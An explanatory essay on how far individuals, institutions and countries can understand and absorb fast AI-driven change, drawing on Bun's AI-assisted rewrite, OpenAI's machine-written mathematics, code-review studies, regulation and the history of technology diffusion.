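In May 2026 one engineer supervised a change to a large program that he had no time to read in full. Bun runs and packages software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) counted 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

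The job took 11 days with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million lines. To read them all in that time, Sumner would have had to read more than one line every second, day and night.

Instead, Sumner concentrated on the process. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then read the resulting guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for faults in it. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions and left the agents to redo the code. Early on, for example, the agents kept disrupting one another's work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands.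 He accepted the translation once Bun's existing tests passed on every platform. The tests made nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux.

Sumner kept control throughout, since he could stop the agents or refuse the result. He could still explain much of the program, because he had kept its old structure so that his team could maintain it. He relied on the tests to predict how the program would behave, and they missed some things. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a placeholder value left in the code cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.

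Most users had nothing new to understand. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since a release on 17 June. Willison (2026) reports that it started 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

The figures come from Sumner's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. The task also suited this kind of supervision unusually well. The old program and its tests defined what the new one should do, so he could recognise a correct result without following how the agents reached it. Someone designing a new program has no such standard and must understand the problem well enough to decide what the tests should check.

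### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematicians faced a harder version of this problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. At an assumed 40 hours each, one mathematician would need 28,880 hours to read them all, or about 14 working years of 2,000 hours. Reading just one manuscript per problem would still take more than seven years. A difficult proof could take a specialist months.

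The model needed much less time. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* gives OpenAI's estimate that the average result used computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each manuscript counts as one result, that comes to about 2,200 hours, roughly a thirteenth of the reading time. This may understate the model's time, because OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and the estimate may not include the failures.

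No mathematician has to read everything, and hardly any could, given the range of subjects. Someone who follows one speciality may find only a few relevant papers and read them in a month or two. The release could exceed a mathematician's limit for mathematics as a whole but fall well within her limit for her own work.

Some experts could not follow even the papers in their own areas. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), though Hector Pasten, a mathematician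 in Chile, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

Experts can fail to follow a paper because it is badly explained, so these complaints shouldn't be treated as evidence for Vinge's goldfish comparison. OpenAI itself called the manuscripts raw research data, and Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said future publications should contain better explanations. If experts can follow the proofs once someone has rewritten them clearly, the obstacle was the writing and the time needed to work through it. If they still can't after years of good exposition, Vinge's view will look stronger.

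### What a machine-checked proof assures

Mathematicians can rely on a proof that none of them understands if a computer has checked it. OpenAI supplied many of its results in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can confirm each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) noted that the formal proofs of ten results that OpenAI released in August contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished step in Lean.

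If the check succeeds and the checking software is sound, the formal statement follows from the axioms. A mathematician can then use the theorem in her own work and predict that nobody will find a counterexample. But she does not learn from the check why the theorem is true or what else the method could prove. Doctors who prescribed aspirin before 1971 were in a similar position, since they knew that it worked but not how.

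The assurance also covers only the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that it matches what mathematicians meant, because one slightly too narrow definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. The formal proof may also differ from the written one. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the solution's Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions. Anyone who reads the paper to learn why the result holds is therefore reading an argument that the computer did not check.

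The 722 manuscripts are far from fully verified. OpenAI's repository lists Lean versions for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae. The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts spotted the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

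On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. The Lean proof is public, and two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining it. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the two have warned that their involvement does not certify the result.

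Another result concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other physicists cannot begin to understand it, however much time or talent they have.

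## How much an institution can understand and absorb

People often keep up with technology through institutions that follow it for them. The villagers in the earlier example needn't study plant genetics if an agricultural service tests new seeds and tells them which to sow. An institution has its own comprehension limit, which may be much higher than that of anyone who works there. Hanson went further in his 1998 comment on Vinge, arguing that even if one person can cope with only so much complexity, there is no such ceiling for all people taken together. Chislenko's hopes for large research organisations rested on a similar idea.

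### Knowledge that no member has

Groups can know things that none of their members could establish alone. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) explained how such knowledge depends on trust. He believed, for instance, that smoking causes lung cancer. He had no evidence for this himself, but he had good reasons to believe that someone else had good reasons to believe it. A layperson's reasons for trusting an expert concern his training and conduct, which she can rarely check directly because she lacks that training. She can ask other experts about him, but then she depends on them.

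Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors that measured how often a beam of light produces a rare kind of particle. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved the particle. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could revise the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

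Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. One is that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or even fully understanding it. The other is that only the community knows it, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know". Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but rejects Hardwig's view that trusting an expert provides no evidence for what the expert claims. On any of these accounts, physicists can use the result, and an institution can act on knowledge that no one in it fully possesses.

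Hardwig's account supports Hanson's claim that groups can understand more than individuals, but it also suggests that groups have limits, because the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. If one AI system writes a program and another reviews it, the chain may end with a machine. Whether the institution understands the program then depends on whether machines count as members. If they do, the limit on what the institution can understand can keep rising as the machines improve, like Lorrey's receding horizon. If they don't, the institution stops understanding the program when its human members, taken together, can no longer predict or control it.

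Even if an institution's understanding includes what its machines understand, people need good reasons to trust those machines. Scientists come to trust one another through long training, and they repeat an important experiment when something about it looks wrong. People have no such history with a new AI model, though they may be able to test it on thousands of cases in a day.

Hanson's claim also includes no deadline. William Bugg, one of the 99 physicists, expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years. Hardwig observed that if one person tried to do the whole experiment alone, the results would be obsolete long before they finished. The same would happen to a team if its field moved fast enough. Adding members helps only up to a point, because 99 people form 4,851 pairs, far too many for everyone to explain their work to everyone else. They have to rely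 on summaries, which take time to write.

### Why the same tool helps some institutions more than others

In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal coined the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Doing its own research leads a firm to discoveries and also makes it better at using other people's. If it stops investing in a fast-moving field, it may later fail to notice what it is missing. Absorptive capacity also depends on how well the employees who follow outside developments can explain them to their colleagues.

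Suppose two hospitals buy the same AI system for reading scans. One employs a physicist who has tested earlier versions and keeps records of their mistakes. When the manufacturer changes the system, she can find out within a week whether it has become worse at spotting tumours in the hospital's own patients. The other hospital relies on the manufacturer's brochure and learns of problems from complaints. If the first hospital can keep up with four times the pace of change that the second can, and the pace doubles every two years, the first will reach its threshold, the point at which it can no longer keep up, four years after the second.

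Whole societies can also be slow to adapt to new tools. The sociologist William Ogburn called this cultural lag in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He argued that tools and machines usually change first, and laws, customs and institutions adjust later. In one of his examples, American employers had been filling factories with dangerous machinery since about 1870, but states did not generally pass laws to compensate injured workers until about 1910.

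An institution can understand a change well and still adapt to it slowly. Many employers opposed paying for injuries, and in 1911 New York's highest court struck down the state's compulsory compensation law. The 40-year lag therefore doesn't measure how long people took to understand that machines injure workers.

### The slowest step

Institutions also gain different amounts from the same tool because they spend different shares of their time on the work it speeds up. Suppose a task takes 100 hours, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent planning, checking and agreeing with colleagues. A tool that makes writing code ten times faster cuts the 30 hours to three, so the whole task takes 73 hours and is finished 1.37 times as fast. At a company where writing code takes 80 of the 100 hours, the same tool cuts the total to 28 hours, so the task is finished 3.57 times as fast.

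The general formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. If a step takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Even an infinitely fast tool would speed up the first company only 1.43 times and the second five times. The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before. If unfamiliar code doubles the second company's 20 hours of other work, its speedup falls from 3.57 times to 2.08 times.

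Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026 with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer raised the total effect to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended raised it to 180%.

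The effect shrank at each stage closer to a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

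Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. If the earlier output grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays fixed, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage's output responds to the previous stage's output, and *σ* measures how easily that earlier output can replace human effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25 (so *ρ* = −3), which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If *θ* is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. This ceiling is lower than the one in Amdahl's law, where people can spend the time they save on the remaining steps. Economists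 use similar models for whole economies.

The developers chose whether to use AI, so the comparison provides weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, although Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they started using it. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies write for themselves. The number of releases is also a rough measure of output, because each release may contain more than before.

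The human stages of a process can be a bottleneck even when people understand the work. They may need time to decide what is worth releasing, or to find customers for it. A slow human step can even help people keep understanding the work, because a company that releases nothing until someone has read it cannot release work faster than people can read it. The company can remove this bottleneck by dropping the requirement that someone read the work first.

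### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software firm that partly did so. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the main version.

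The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each one's output after starting with the change among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. This removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of events that affected everyone, such as holidays.

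Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise may have had other causes, and the main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output barely changed when the company announced the goal. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing with use, taking about nine months to double. Starting to use AI raised output by an average of 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. With the same tools, the firm absorbed AI much better in its newer code than in its older code, perhaps because the newer code also used more modern technology.

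Reviewers had more trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month and approved many more without comment. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

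If these percentages start from the same baseline as the 3.1-fold growth, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. Human review grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the rest of the new pull requests were reviewed by machines or approved without comment.

It is harder to tell whether the company passed its comprehension limit. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, so the software apparently remained about as reliable in the short term. He et al. caution that this measure misses many defects and is weak evidence of how hard the code will be to maintain. They also regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI tools and did not limit spending on them. Developers chose when to start using the tools,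 and estimates of the average effect of starting range from about 14% to 42% depending on the method.

Reviewers can also use AI to understand more than they could alone. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 13% to 23% let it produce review comments on its own. Interviews suggested that growing workloads had pushed developers towards AI review, though the survey could not establish the cause. Review counts can't show whether someone who approved a change without comment studied it carefully with an AI system's help or only glanced at a summary.

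*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a more direct test. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research at an AI company, such as a change in how it trains a model, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. The team would pass if, for each important aspect of the research, at least one of them understood it, which is close to Hardwig's "we know". Members would need to understand the design and the code's behaviour thoroughly, but they would not have to explain the model's inner workings better than anyone else in the industry can. A team that failed would have to stop work on that part until it fixed the problem.

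Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme for advanced AI that makes continued development depend on such evidence, so nobody knows how many teams would pass. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more and that his colleagues increasingly depended on models "even to perceive the world". An AI laboratory may know far more about AI than a hospital does but understand less of its own work, because so much more work happens there each day.

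### Rules that arrive late

Legal scholars call the gap between fast-changing technology and slower-moving law the pacing problem. Legislators have to notice a problem, gather evidence, agree on a text and give people time to comply. An AI system that drafted laws ten times faster would shorten only one of these steps. Regulators who act early may write rules for products that nobody ends up selling, but if they wait for better evidence, the technology may be too widespread to change easily.

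One response to rapid change is to leave the newest technology out of official guidance. In 2026 American bank regulators revised their guidance on the computer models that banks use to make decisions. The revision excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as Bodkin and colleagues point out. The regulators come close to admitting that the technology is changing too fast for their guidance, though banks that use such systems still have to manage them.

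The European Union tried to set rules in advance. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. One duty is to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits. The duties were to apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. A hospital in the EU that uses AI to read scans may therefore have to wait an extra year for the protections.

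Limited understanding may be part of the explanation. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to meet the duties, and standards are hard to write for systems whose behaviour even their makers cannot fully explain. But experts from many countries and companies also have to agree on each standard, which can take years even for simple products. Several governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law, which may have had more to do with staff and budgets than with understanding.

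Another explanation is political. In 2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies asked for a pause, arguing that the rules were complicated and would make Europe less competitive. The US government had also criticised European regulation of technology. People who want a delay for these reasons may understand both AI and the law very well.

The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which take effect on 2 December 2026. European lawmakers could evidently still agree on new rules for a harm they recognised. The postponement is clear evidence that adaptation took longer than they had planned. Showing that the EU had passed its comprehension limit would also require evidence that its officials could no longer predict what AI systems would do or which rules would help.

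### Different speeds and a "social singularity"

Differences between political systems may persist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) contrasts the EU's stricter law with China's binding rules and the United States' voluntary approach. He thinks AI is already developing and spreading at several speeds. The EU's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese state can restrict how companies use AI because it controls the economy. Early decisions can also last for generations. In 1846, Britain passed a law to settle a dispute between railway companies over track width, and such choices become expensive to reverse once people have built around them.

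These differences support the idea that the singularity has many dates, but most of those dates are facts about places, like the year a country opened its first railway. A date is observer-relative only if it depends on what a country's institutions can follow. A country that restricts AI may reach its threshold later because less changes at home, even if its institutions are no better at understanding the technology.

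Jedlička's account of a "social singularity" is more unusual. He criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over decisions while people offer little resistance. In his view, people will react to what they think AI is about to do, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect a technological singularity could organise, protest, invest or legislate long before anyone builds a superintelligence. A social singularity occurs when such reactions become powerful enough to redirect the development, use or regulation of AI. It could come before the technological singularity or prevent it.

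This adds a different kind of threshold. Beliefs cause it, but it is an event in society, so its date does not depend on whose understanding is meant. Each society could have its own. Jedlička distinguishes it from ordinary protest or regulatory delay but does not say how large a change of direction must be, so people could disagree for years about whether one had happened. His historical examples show that societies have resisted new technology before, but he does not claim that they predict what will happen with AI.

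He does expect the timing to be hard to predict, and cites a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter that shows why. In one example, 100 people are in a square. One will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. The first person starts, the others follow in turn, and all 100 end up rioting. But if the person who would have joined after one rioter waits for two instead, the riot stops with the first person, although the crowd is almost identical. These are thresholds for acting rather than for understanding, but the model shows how a large number of individual thresholds can produce one sudden event, or none.

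A social singularity would also affect the threshold dates in the four-step argument, in which observers cannot influence the pace of change, *C*(*t*). Some people and institutions would reach their thresholds later or never if fear of AI led governments to slow its development, and sooner if that fear set off a race between countries.

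## How unevenly new technology reaches people, firms and countries

The pace of change a person has to follow depends partly on which technologies have reached her. In the four-step argument, however, everyone faces the same pace, *C*(*t*), and only their limits differ. The villagers in the earlier example face much slower change than the AI researcher, even though they live in the same year.

### Four dates for one technology

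The arrival of a technology can mean access, adoption, adaptation or transformation. A hospital has access to an AI system for reading scans once a company offers one that the hospital can afford and may legally use. It adopts the system when its radiologists start using it. It adapts when it retrains them, decides who is responsible for a missed tumour and changes how scans move between departments. The hospital may never reach transformation, which would mean organising diagnosis in a way that no longer works without the system.

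The four dates can lie close together. From 1997, mobile phone companies extended their networks along the coast of Kerala in southern India. Fishermen bought phones and began calling several markets from their boats before choosing where to land. The economist Robert Jensen reported in 2007 that fish prices, which had differed widely between beaches on the same morning, became almost uniform soon after the phones came into use. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% and buyers paid about 4% less. The boats, nets and beaches did not have to change.

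The order can also change. A university may rewrite its exams because students have access to AI chatbots, even if none of its lecturers use them.

### The S-shaped curve

If one plots the share of a population that uses a technology against time, the line usually looks like a stretched S. It rises slowly while the technology is expensive or unfamiliar, then steeply, and flattens when few non-users remain. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve,

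*F*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *F* is the share of users, *m* is the year in which half the population has adopted the technology and *k* sets the speed.

The spread of electric motors through American factories followed such a curve closely. David (1990), an economic historian, wrote that motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and estimated that they needed about two more decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. A logistic curve drawn through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919 gives 81% for 1929 and takes 30 years to climb from 10% to 90%.

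Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve for different reasons. People may copy users they know, as in an epidemic, so that adoption speeds up as users become more common and slows when few people are left to persuade. But even if everyone knows about the technology from the start, a steadily falling price can produce the same curve when most people would pay a moderate price and only a few would pay much more or much less. The curve alone therefore can't show whether late adopters failed to understand the technology, couldn't afford it or had no use for it.

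It also makes gaps between groups hard to interpret. Suppose two groups of factories follow the electrification curve ten years apart. At first the leaders' share of users is more than four times the followers'. The ratio falls from then on, but the gap in percentage points widens to 35 before it closes. For years, observers could correctly report that the divide was growing or shrinking, depending on which measure they used.

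### Why factories took 45 years

Steam engines still provided about 80% of mechanical drive around 1900, according to Devine (1983). Electric motors reached about 78% in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory. Part of the delay was due to a lack of access, as electricity rates fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, when large regional power stations replaced generators in individual plants.

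Factory owners who could get electricity often had good reason to wait, because their steam-powered factories still worked and scrapping them would have lost money. Many added electric motors to the old equipment, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. This arrangement, called group drive, kept much of the old layout. The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order materials moved through it. Workers could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

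David and Wright connect this reorganisation to a sudden rise in productivity growth. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. They also credit changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and employers had become more selective about whom they hired and kept.

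Individual firms benefited from electrification before the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not. Average wages rose too, but skilled workers gained more and labour's share of income fell. The study attributes delays in adoption to slow progress in power transmission and finance, so a mill owner who understood motors but had no power line nearby might still have had to use steam.

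Industries can adopt a technology at different times and still be transformed at about the same time. Factories had bought their motors over several decades, but in the national surge, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups within the same ten years, because cheap power, rising wages and plentiful investment reached most industries together.

### Sandberg's question

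A single technology stops dividing people into users and non-users once nearly everyone has it. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Sandberg argued that when new technologies keep coming, differences between groups will grow if technology builds on itself and advances faster than knowledge of it spreads. He argued that exponential growth in technology will make these differences grow exponentially too. He wondered whether this could end in a singularity in which groups diverge strongly or one small group becomes totally dominant.

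Whether the gap between leaders and followers grows depends partly on whether it is measured as a ratio or as an absolute difference. If the leaders' technology becomes twice as capable every *D* years, and the followers are always *n* years behind, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 2^(*n*/*D*). With a doubling time of two years and a lag of six, the leaders are always eight times as capable, although the absolute difference grows without limit. If the doubling time then falls to one year and the lag remains six, the ratio rises to 64. If the lag also halves, the ratio returns to eight. The ratio grows without limit only if progress keeps accelerating faster than lags shorten.

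Sandberg described several forces that help the leaders. A group with a useful new technology has an advantage that makes it more likely to get the next one early. Rich countries can pay for more scientists and engineers. Researchers in poor countries often couldn't afford the main journals in their fields and had trouble publishing in them. People with advanced knowledge may also exchange it mostly with one another, because outsiders have little to offer.

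Other forces help latecomers. Scientists publish much of their most expensive work openly, so latecomers can use it without repeating it. Someone who sells knowledge still has it afterwards, and the buyer may become a better customer. Developers usually need a mass market to recover the cost of an expensive product. Sandberg recalled that Swedes in the 1980s called the mobile phone a "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 so many people owned one that it no longer marked anyone as rich.

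He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything. New products increasingly need specialists from many fields, and a group that hires them all is no longer small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy in size. AI could weaken this limit, because a laboratory might run thousands of copies of an AI specialist instead of hiring people. Sandberg made few assumptions about amplified intelligence. He expected it to speed up growth greatly but thought it could also speed up diffusion, and it wasn't obvious to him which effect would be stronger.

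### Two centuries of catching up

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured both how late new technologies reached countries and how much they were used after they arrived. They studied the spread of 25 technologies, invented over about two hundred years, across 139 countries. After they adjusted for income, the diffusion curves for a given technology had much the same shape everywhere. A curve further to the right meant that the technology had arrived later, a delay they called the adoption lag. They called the height of the curve the intensity of use, which was lower in countries that used the technology less even after it arrived.

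On average, countries adopted a new technology 42 years after its invention, but this lag fell from 130 years for mechanised spindles to 47 for electricity, 14 for mobile phones and six for the internet. The spread between countries shrank even more. The fastest tenth of countries had electricity within 16 years of its invention, while the slowest tenth took 71 years or longer. For the internet, the fastest tenth took at most three years and the slowest tenth nine or longer. Comin (2016) calls this convergence dramatic.

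Gaps in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. Countries outside the West used the average technology about half as intensively as Western countries did, and the gap was larger for recent inventions than for old ones. Their average intensity was about 83% of the Western level for spindles and 47% for the internet, though the decline was not steady, with cars at 27% and personal computers at 55%. Western countries' average income rose from 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in diffusion account for about three quarters of that increase. Adoption lags mattered a great deal in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use was the main cause in the twentieth.

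The convergence in lags may have been weaker than it looks. Nobody in 2017 could have observed a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 1983, and the estimate for the internet comes from only 42 countries. Comin and Mestieri also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

Their results still partly answer Sandberg. New technologies have reached poor countries sooner and sooner, so the forces that help followers have been stronger at the stage of access and first use, but incomes still diverged. Sandberg had expected something similar within information technology, with access spreading rapidly and people coming to differ mainly in how well they used it.

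### Who uses AI

AI chatbots nearly eliminated the wait for access. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people with an internet connection in most countries could access it that week. Most of the differences since then have been in adoption and use.

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and this change in the question raised the figure to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes to the broader question rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

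The bureau then changed its wording again, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms that said they did not know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. Even under the old name, almost one firm in ten did not know whether it used AI, perhaps because software companies add AI features to products that firms already use.

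Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used an AI model to average the six surveys up to early October. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and between 21% and 24% in each size group below 50. Use varies about as much by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI in the spring, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. Farming, transport and construction were among the industries that used AI least, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

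AI use also varies widely within industries. In health care and social assistance, 27.6% of businesses used AI in early October, slightly more than in the economy as a whole. But Kent Applied found that AI was only about half as common in nursing homes and other residential care as in outpatient services such as doctors' offices.

Estimates of AI adoption from around the end of 2025 vary much more when researchers change whom they ask. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, counts firms equally and then weights them by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the business survey with a survey of individuals. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.

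| Respondents | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US firms, weighted by employment | The same | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US individuals | Generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Their firm actively uses AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

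The first figure is low partly because most firms are small and each firm counts equally, whatever its size. Employees may also use chatbots at work without their employer's knowledge. A reader could therefore conclude from the first row that AI has not arrived in American business and from the last row that it has, even though both rows cover roughly the same months.

Figures for other countries have the same problem. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, summarizes an OECD report on AI use in the group's member countries, which are mostly rich. About 20.3% of firms there used AI in 2025, compared with 52.1% of firms with at least 250 employees. The OECD expects the gap to widen by 2030 unless governments do more to help, with more than 80% of large firms and about 45% of all firms using AI. The gap would grow from 32 percentage points to at least 35,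 but the ratio between the two rates would fall from 2.6 to 1.8, as one would expect when two groups are at different points on an S-shaped curve.

The differences are much larger between rich and poor countries. In September 2025 Anthropic compared each country's share of conversations with its model Claude to that country's share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of conversations was about 4.6 times its share of population, India's about a quarter and Nigeria's a fifth. These figures miss people who use ChatGPT or a Chinese model instead, but they suggest that Comin and Mestieri's pattern of quick arrival followed by very unequal use may be repeating.

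### Using AI and reorganising around it

Many firms that have adopted AI have changed little else. Two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Around nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by an average of 1.4% and employment falling by 0.7%. Employees expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

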